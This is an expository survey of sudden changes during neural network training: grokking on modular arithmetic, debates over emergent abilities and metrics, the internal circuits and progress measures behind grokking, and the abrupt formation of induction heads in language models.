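# Sudden changes within a training run: grokking, induction heads and hidden progress

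## Sudden changes during training and the discovery of grokking

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run starts with random weights and changes them in small steps. A copy of the network saved partway through is called a checkpoint. Each step moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss, a number that is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answers. In most runs the loss falls fairly smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly. But some abilities barely show up in the usual measurements for a long time, then appear within a small part of the run.

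The two most closely studied cases of sudden change during training are grokking and the formation of induction heads. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer those too. Induction heads are components of language models that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and they form within a short window of training. The question in both cases is whether anything was changing before the jump. If so, measuring that change might make it possible to predict the jump.

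### A table with half its entries missing

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in missing entries in tables like school multiplication tables. Their best-known table is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around after 96, so x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. For instance, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. Excluding division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The researchers used a random half of them as training data, the examples a network learns from. They held back the other half as test data to see whether the network generalises, meaning whether it correctly fills in entries it was not trained on.

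The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input showed that 12 is next to 13, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku. They used a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (here the symbols of one equation), moves information from earlier positions to later ones through components called attention heads, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Theirs was tiny, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

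In the headline run, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, which a network could achieve by memorising. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, then climbed and was nearly perfect by around step 1,000,000. A practitioner watching the usual curves could reasonably have stopped the run at step 10,000 and concluded that the network had overfitted, meaning that it had only memorised its training examples.

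The climb was not quick in absolute terms, and its lateness is more remarkable than its steepness. The well-known graph of this run has a logarithmic time axis, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which is nine-tenths of the run, takes up only as much room as the stretch from 100 to 1,000.

The run used Adam, a standard rule for updating the weights from the slope of the loss. It did not use weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero that practitioners often add. The researchers left it out to show how late generalisation can begin, but included it in most of their other experiments. On another table, which lists the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

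The amount of training data affected the wait even more. On the same table of rearrangements, with around 25–30% of all entries used for training, removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the median time before the network generalised. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply the wait by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With ample data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some tables the network never generalised within the allotted steps, and for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 this was true even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

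Grokking therefore occurs in only a small part of the possible settings, where the data are barely sufficient and training continues far longer than seems sensible. Later work has found other limits. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and found that they grokked only within a narrow range of regularisation strengths. (Regularisation techniques, such as weight decay, limit how freely a network fits its data.) Both too little and too much weight decay prevented generalisation. The headline run of 2022 grokked without any weight decay, so the position of the range clearly depends on the rest of the set-up. Explaining why the delay occurs requires looking inside the network.

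### Three things that people call sudden

Grokking is a jump in performance within one network during training. Jumps also appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on a graph of performance against model size is a separate model at the end of its training run, so a jump between neighbouring points doesn't show whether the larger model acquired the ability suddenly or gradually.

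The third kind comes from how the model is scored. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 35% |

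The first row rises in equal steps, but anyone who sees only the second will report that the model suddenly became able to do the task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about jumps between model sizes in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They concede that tokens are not independent, but treating them as if they were reproduces the shape of the published curves. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The calculation does not depend on model size, so it applies equally well to training steps.

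Accuracy can hide gradual improvement even when the answer is a single token, because an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks it first. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its accuracy can stay at zero throughout if some wrong answer always remains slightly more probable.

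Some grokking is an artifact of how accuracy is measured. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which the training and test losses both shrink exponentially, the test loss somewhat more slowly. Accuracy depends on whether the loss has fallen below a fixed threshold, so the "grokking time" is the interval between the two losses crossing it, and the model undergoes no qualitative change. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar for a network that learns to imitate the numerical outputs of another network. Measuring accuracy in such a task requires choosing how close an output must be to count as correct. When a single run was plotted under several such tolerances, some showed striking grokking and others showed none, although the training and test losses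 fell together throughout.

In modular arithmetic, too, the long delay appears in the loss as well as the accuracy. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo a small prime. Training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was roughly 0.06. The test loss fell below that level only after 3,000 to 4,000 passes, which is when the test accuracy rose. The delay was longer on the division table of Power and colleagues, where the test loss climbed from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Test accuracy did not show that deterioration because it was already near the floor. The threshold used to compute accuracy hides such changes and makes the eventual rise sharper. As Kumar and colleagues point out, grokking in the loss implies grokking in accuracy. The reverse does not hold, so a report of grokking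 based on accuracy alone deserves some suspicion.

### Progress measures and phase transitions

Measuring loss instead of accuracy removes an artefact but doesn't give warning of a jump. In the division run, the test loss rose for 100,000 steps, and the training loss was no longer informative once the network had fitted its examples. Forecasters would like a progress measure, which *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines as a quantity that moves before the jump, varies more smoothly than the jump does, and has a causal link to it. The paper credits the idea to Barak and colleagues (2022). The causal condition matters most because it excludes quantities like the number of steps so far, which rises smoothly before every jump but is no help in predicting one. To establish the causal link, researchers usually need to know which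 part of the network produces the ability, so that they can remove that part and check whether the ability disappears. Nanda and colleagues could do this because they had worked out the algorithm inside a network that had grokked.

In machine learning, "phase change" and "phase transition" commonly mean any abrupt, qualitative change during training. Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly, for a change that becomes discontinuous or singular as the system grows without limit. Any finite system produces a rounded curve, and a steep one may come from a smooth crossover, which would stay rounded however large the system became. We therefore can't tell from a single steep training curve whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense or a crossover.

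Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, made the strict claim testable for modular addition. They needed something to enlarge, and chose the modulus, running through 13 prime numbers while keeping the network the same. For each prime they varied the share of the table used for training, with 50 random starts per setting, and measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. Three things would happen at a true transition:

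- The change from diffuse to concentrated activity should grow steeper with larger primes, and it did.
- The curves of a certain statistic, one for each prime, should cross at a common point. They crossed where training data made up about 39% of the table, or 42% in a finer sweep with primes up to 397.
- The variation between random starts should keep growing with the prime at its peak instead of levelling off. The data clearly favoured growth over a simple levelling-off curve.

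This is decent evidence for a transition in the strict sense, but it counts only against the simplest alternative explanation and covers only one network width. The type of transition is unsettled. The theoretical analysis in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) supports a first-order transition, such as melting, in which two distinct states can coexist. Bi and colleagues saw one hint of a first-order transition at their largest primes, but no sign of the two coexisting groups of networks that should accompany it.

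They varied the amount of data and measured each network late in training, once it had settled. They found the border between amounts of data that lead to one kind of network and amounts that lead to the other. Their test does not address whether the jump in accuracy within a single run, which made grokking famous, is a transition in the strict sense.

### How common grokking is outside toy tasks

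Researchers can produce grokking on ordinary data by changing the training setup. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and the properties of molecules. For the digits, the researchers cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant to make them unusually large. On the film reviews, with initial weights six times the normal size, the network overfitted within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, without the sharp jump seen on the arithmetic tasks. With standard initial weights, neither the reviews nor the molecules showed grokking.

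Grokking is hard to define in language models, the case that matters most for prediction. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, the model sees most of its data about once. It doesn't get the thousands of repetitions that let a small network memorise its table, and researchers don't hold back half of a well-defined task for testing. They therefore have to choose substitutes for training accuracy and test accuracy. An early attempt, *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), compared the overall pretraining loss, which falls quickly, with the ability to copy from the preceding text, which lags and then abruptly levels off near its maximum. The pattern resembles grokking, but a falling loss on fresh text is quite different from memorising a training set.

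In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters (weights). It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many sub-networks and sends any given input through only a few of them. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the researchers recorded which training texts the model had "memorised", meaning that its loss on those texts had become low and stayed low. They compared this with its scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They describe local grokking, in which the model memorises particular groups of texts early and its scores on related test questions rise some time afterwards, with longer delays for groups memorised later. They did not find grokking across the board, in which the model would memorise most data together and later improve suddenly on most tests.

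The method gives reasons for caution. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Questions grouped this way will show a leap at that checkpoint almost regardless of the underlying process, so the steepness of the curves is weak evidence and only the delay is informative. They also trained each checkpoint further to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining itself.

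The same study proposes a way to track generalisation without any tests. During training, the routes that different texts took through the experts grew more alike, even after the loss on those texts had settled. This change had absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with test scores, but they were calculated over at most ten checkpoints, and the quantities were all drifting in one direction. The similarity between routes might serve as a progress measure, but the study doesn't establish a causal link.

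Muckatira and colleagues built a closer analogue of the original experiment. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then searched the training text for the critical phrase of each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". Pairs whose phrase occurred word for word served as training data, and the rest as test data.

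For five grammatical phenomena, the first group reached 80% accuracy before the second. The lag was 100 to 900 steps in the 60-million-parameter model. Random divisions into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce it. The metric objection is not strong here, because the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, which has no threshold, rose over the same period for most of the phenomena.

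This is the best evidence so far for something like grokking in ordinary pretraining, but it is modest. The five phenomena come from a collection of 67 sets of sentence pairs. The researchers excluded most of these, including 19 that the models mastered too early and 27 that they never mastered. A sixth set passed every filter but showed no lag. The random divisions also don't rule out the possibility that a model learns the grammar of common words first, since phrases that occur verbatim in the training text will tend to consist of more common words. And the lag of a few hundred steps is much shorter than in grokking, where a network can memorise its training data and then need a hundred times as many steps as that took to begin generalising.

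Grokking first appeared in work on numbers, but language models can learn about numbers gradually. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of general text and tracked how the models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. The representations developed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and it became possible to read off a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Both changes were smooth, "with no phase transition". They then trained the same architecture from scratch only on additions of numbers up to three digits, with about 500,000 different sums repeated roughly 1,000 times. With one common optimiser, the model grokked from one of two random starts and never generalised from the other. The two experiments differ in more than repetition, so they do not isolate a cause. They fit the view that grokking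 is specific to repeated training on a small, closed set of examples, and that the same kind of content in a broad stream of text need not produce it.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, take that view further. They class grokking as an edge case, a surprising behaviour that plays no noticeable part in practical deep learning. It typically needs small algorithmic datasets, attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed, and versions on other kinds of data depended on inflated initial weights. They add that much of its dramatic appearance comes from the choice of metric. They are largely right that grokking is rare, and the pretraining studies do not overturn this. Li and colleagues looked for the classical pattern and did not find it, and the grammatical lags are a milder effect. Jeffares and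 van der Schaar slightly overstate the role of the metric, because Kumar and colleagues, whom they cite on this point, found that the delay in modular arithmetic also appears in the loss.

They conclude that researchers should stop treating grokking as a puzzle for its own sake and use it to test general theories of learning. For example, they see grokking as a reason to look for better internal measures of progress whenever a jump in training surprises researchers.

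## What happens inside a network before it suddenly generalises

Nanda and colleagues obtained internal measures of this kind by working out how a grokked network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs as training data. They used strong weight decay and computed each step from the whole training set, so each step was one epoch, or pass through the data. The network soon fitted its training pairs but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise.

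### Addition as rotation

Numbers modulo 113 behave like positions on a clock with 113 hours. Starting at 50 and moving on by 80 takes you past zero to 17. The network had learned a version of this, in which it represented each input a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. With k = 1, the angle is a's position on the clock. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next moves 14 positions, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle 14 times. Nanda and colleagues call k a frequency, and their main network relied on five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

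To add two numbers, the network has to get from the separate angles of a and b to the angle of a + b. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The attention heads and the layer of 512 neurons after them compute these products. The final weights then apply the first identity again, with a change of sign, to compare the result with every candidate answer c. The network's raw score for c, called a logit, is roughly a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five key frequencies k. For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns at all five frequencies, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

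Take a = 50 and b = 80, so that the right answer is 17. If the five frequencies have equal weight, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |

The last row shows why one frequency is not enough. Since 14 × 8 = 112, an error of 8 brings the angle at k = 14 almost back to its correct position, and the cosine is 0.998. A network using only that frequency could barely distinguish 9 from 17. At k = 35, the same error puts the angle on the opposite side of the circle, which lowers the total.

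Fitting sines and cosines to a network doesn't prove that it uses them, so the researchers also ran ablations, removing or overwriting parts of the network and measuring the effect. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. The researchers found ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, two for each frequency. Erasing these raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Networks trained from four other random starts used the same method, each with its own three or four key frequencies.

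### Progress that the test loss does not show

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the run and ask how much of it each earlier version of the network already had. They defined two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls when the rotation method starts to give good answers by itself, even if the full network still gets them wrong.
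- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed and everything else stays. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five does little harm to a network that has only memorised. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on rotation for examples that it used to handle by memory.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorising and was not yet using the frequencies it would later use.

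From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, the training and test loss curves were flat, with training loss low and test loss high. But excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the weights shrank. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation, a circuit being a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. When they kept only the key frequencies, the network performed better than it did intact. It could therefore partly generalise before its test loss fell, but the memorised material was still adding noise to every answer.

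The test loss dropped suddenly in the third phase, cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The total size of the weights fell sharply as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. The network had already built most of the circuit responsible for the drop in test loss before the drop occurred.

This is good evidence of gradual progress beneath a jump, and the ablations provide the causal link that a progress measure needs. A control run without weight decay supports the same conclusion, since the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise. But not all the changes were smooth, as the restricted loss bent downwards when grokking began and cleanup was quick. The researchers also trained a small transformer on five-digit additions, drawing new random examples at every step. It had nothing to memorise, so training and test loss coincided, yet the loss still fell in sudden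 drops as the network learned individual digits of the answer. When they restricted training to 700 examples, a gap opened between training and test loss and the network grokked. Scarce data seem to account for the delay in grokking, but some of the abruptness occurs even when data are plentiful.

The measures also depend on hindsight. To calculate either of them at epoch 5,000, one has to know which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute excluded loss for all 56 distinct frequencies and take the largest value, but one would still have to know that the network is going to add by rotation. They acknowledge that their measures fit small networks on one task, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. A researcher who sees restricted loss falling can tell that something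 is under way, but not whether the jump is 1,000 epochs off or 10,000.

Other measures need less prior knowledge. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits a network into its final layer and everything before it. It measures how easily linear boundaries can separate the internal representations of inputs with different answers, which requires knowing the answers but not the algorithm the network learns. On modular addition, combining permutations and a third task, separability improved gradually from early in training. On test inputs, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the final layer was mainly fitting the training examples. These results suggest that hidden progress isn't limited to one circuit or one way of measuring it, though where only 5% of the improvement came before the rise, a forecaster would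 have had very little evidence to use.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose an even simpler measure for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the network's internal vectors for successive numbers. They report that this distance and the test loss change almost identically. The distance is therefore a convenient substitute for test data, but because it moves with the test loss, it gives no advance warning of generalisation.

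### Why the generalising circuit wins, and why it is late

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that weight decay can lead a network to change its method even after it answers every training example correctly. At that point, the network can still lower its loss by producing larger logits, which make its predictions more confident but usually require larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours efficient circuits, which produce large logits from small weights. If a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, training can reduce the combined loss and weight penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and letting the memorising one shrink.

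Grokking then needs three conditions: the network has one circuit that generalises and one that does not, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell after a delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, there was no delay.

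The generalising circuit is more efficient than memorising only above some critical dataset size. Memorising has to accommodate each new training example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A circuit that adds correctly can handle new examples without larger weights. The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and found that these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits as the training set grew, while networks with the generalising circuit did not.

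The idea of a critical size led to two predictions of behaviour that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported:

- *Ungrokking*: a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough part of the same data. It did. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero around a threshold size, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the threshold lay, as the theory also predicted.
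- *Semi-grokking*: close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture and make a late jump to only middling accuracy. The theory allowed this without strictly requiring it. In 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended this way.

Ungrokking is the more impressive result, because the network lost an ability without seeing any new examples. That is hard to explain unless the relative efficiency of the two solutions matters. The result also replicated on other tasks. Gu and colleagues argue that test accuracy is limited not just by the number of training pairs but also by how they are spread over the table, because the network answers an unseen pair by analogy with nearby training pairs. They could control this limit by choosing which pairs to train on.

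Efficiency explains why the network eventually switches to the generalising circuit, but not why it switches late. Varma and colleagues assume that the network learns this circuit more slowly, and they leave open why. They also acknowledge a larger gap in their explanation, which relies on weight decay even though some networks grok without it.

### Runs without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay or, in some runs, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Power and colleagues' main run grokked without weight decay. The way computers round numbers explains much of this apparent contradiction.

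Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss without changing any answer, just by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. They found that after this point the updates pointed largely along the existing weights, and so did little except enlarge them. This continues until rounding error affects the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the right answer's logit is roughly 16 ahead of all the others, the computer gives it a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0. The training signal for the right answer disappears, and learning stops.

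On this account, an unregularised network groks only if it generalises before rounding errors stop it from learning. More data make the training set harder to fit, which delays the breakdown. Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. At intermediate dataset sizes, test accuracy started to climb but stopped improving when the rounding errors set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. They also replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially. With 40% of the pairs as training data, networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked, still without weight decay and with their weights growing throughout.

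In a second intervention, aimed at the delay, the researchers removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. Networks then generalised with no initial period of overfitting, in one case reaching perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing the suspected cause removed the delay. It also gives weight decay a second role besides favouring efficiency, because weight decay pulls the weights back along the direction in which they would otherwise grow.

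The optimiser may also have helped the headline run. Thilak and colleagues (2022) noticed that unregularised networks trained with Adam and similar optimisers often show "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss, around the time they grok. *Progress Measures for Grokking* linked the spikes to imprecise loss calculations, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) confirms that they vanish when the loss calculation alone is done in 64-bit arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may free a network from the frozen state before it becomes permanent. Slingshots aren't necessary for grokking in general, because many of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without them.

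The two results are therefore compatible. Power and colleagues trained their network on half of its table and Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30%, a difference in the direction the rounding account would predict. The two set-ups also differ in several other ways, so it is not settled which of the possible influences enabled the headline run to generalise.

Grokking with growing weights shows that weight decay isn't the only route to grokking, but it doesn't refute the efficiency account. Mathematical work that both Varma's and Prieto's teams cite shows that, for certain networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin between right and wrong answers relative to the size of the weights, even after a perfect fit. That is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Training without weight decay may therefore slowly favour the efficient circuit, provided that rounding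 errors don't stop the process first.

### Waiting at a barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a rival explanation that involves no gradual construction. They compare a network before grokking to a ball resting in a shallow valley beside a deeper one. Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the updates noisy. The ball stays in the shallow valley until a chance run of noisy updates carries it over the ridge into the deeper one.

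The researchers studied linear networks, which only multiply and add and are simple enough to analyse exactly. Theirs had three layers, 170 weights and two features to learn. In such a network, the strength of a feature is the product of weights from all three layers, and the penalty on large weights rises very steeply when that strength is near zero. Learning a little of a feature therefore adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, which creates the ridge, and the total falls below its starting point only when the network learns much of the feature. To trap a network behind the ridge, the researchers first trained it with a penalty so strong that it could not keep one of the features, then relaxed the penalty. The network stayed without the feature for about 5,500 epochs and then acquired it abruptly. When they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the waiting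 time changed exponentially, as the physics of escape over a barrier predicts.

If grokking generally worked like this, it would be hard to forecast. A network that depends on a lucky series of jitters makes no steady progress, so a progress measure would have little to detect. But this account can't apply to Nanda and colleagues' main run. They used all the training data at every step, so there was no batch noise to drive an escape, and they observed the circuit growing throughout the plateau.

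The linear networks also behaved differently from networks that grok. Started from ordinary random weights, they learned both features in about 10 epochs. The long delays appeared only when Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped the networks first, whereas networks learning modular arithmetic grok from ordinary random starts. Using just 25 training examples, Ersoy and Wiesner did produce the familiar gap between training and test error, but that network also started in the trap, and it never memorised its data. The stated batch size was 64, larger than the training set, so it is unclear how much batch noise there was to drive the escape. Extending the explanation to ordinary, nonlinear networks assumes that they have similar transitions, and nobody has yet shown noise-driven escape in a standard grokking task. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena,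 which seems right. Their account is best read as a mechanism for some delayed learning, not as a competing description of the modular-addition circuit.

The evidence that grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's strict sense is easier to reconcile with gradual circuit formation. Bi and colleagues found a boundary between amounts of training data, not between moments in a run, so a network on either side of it could still reach its outcome gradually. Similarly, water freezes at a definite temperature, but a pond can take all night to ice over. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size is the same sort of boundary, separating the amounts of data at which a network ends up memorising from those at which it ends up generalising.

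The two boundaries differ, however. Bi and colleagues put theirs at around 40% of the table, after training for at most 40,000 steps. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise from 16% or less, some of them after millions of epochs. The architectures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but training time may explain part of the gap, since a network that looks settled at step 40,000 may still generalise later.

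## The abrupt formation of induction heads and how far it can be predicted

Induction heads form during ordinary pretraining in language models of very different sizes, while grokking is rare outside small, repeated tasks. Induction heads are therefore a better test of whether anyone can predict a sudden change. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

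### Two heads in sequence

An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and copies information mainly from positions whose keys match the query. In "Mr Dursley … Mr", the useful position is "Dursley", but nothing about that word by itself matches "Mr". Two heads in different layers get round this:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, writes into each position what the token before it was. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information "preceded by Mr".
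2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the second "Mr" that matches positions marked "preceded by Mr". It therefore attends to "Dursley" and raises that word's logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with a random sequence that appears twice, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. The second step uses the output of the first, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to apply the rule.

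### The jump in 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model uses the text in its prompt to predict or perform better without any change to its weights. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the score is in nats. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gives the 50th.

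The score was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run. (For their small models, the researchers put the window at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.) Induction heads formed during the rise in the score. At the same time, the loss curve showed a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than before or after.

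Individual predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had appeared earlier in the text. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

None of this shows that the heads cause the improvement. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never acquired much in-context learning, but they differ from deeper models in many ways. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough to form them. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion that the model learns. The key for "Dursley" then contains information about "Mr" without a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys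 did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer ones acquired it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it. The smeared-key experiment intervenes on the heads' formation, so it tests whether their appearance produced the ability.

The ablations were nevertheless the strongest evidence for small models. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues call the result suggestive for small models that also had the usual layers of neurons. For their full-scale models, they had no complete ablations and only about 15 checkpoints per run, and they stress that the evidence is correlational. They also give a rival explanation, that the window may be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, with induction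 as only one result.

### Copying and few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt challenged the larger claim in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes how inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

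Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Removing induction heads also seemed to matter, but some of them ranked in the top 2% as function-vector heads. When the researchers kept those and removed only other induction heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell little more than when they removed heads at random. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

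Much of the conflict comes from using two different measures. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a head that copies them lowers the loss on late tokens and raises Olsson and colleagues' score. In the few-shot tests, the right answer did not appear in the prompt, so literal copying could not supply it. When Yin and Steinhardt computed Olsson and colleagues' score for their models above 345 million parameters, the order reversed, and removing induction heads did more harm. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between the two measures in three further models. The results for small models still conflict. Olsson and colleagues found large effects in them, whereas in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the score no more than removing random heads did.

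The distinction matters for prediction because only one of the two abilities develops abruptly. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven models from the public Pythia series. Induction heads appeared sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, but it kept improving gradually for the rest of training.

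Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a precursor, a component that has to form before an ability can appear. The order of events fits this idea, but they did not test whether function-vector heads would form without induction heads.

### Why the heads form abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with randomly chosen labels and then repeated one of them, so the network had to look up the answer in the prompt. It soon learned to pick one of the two labels shown, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

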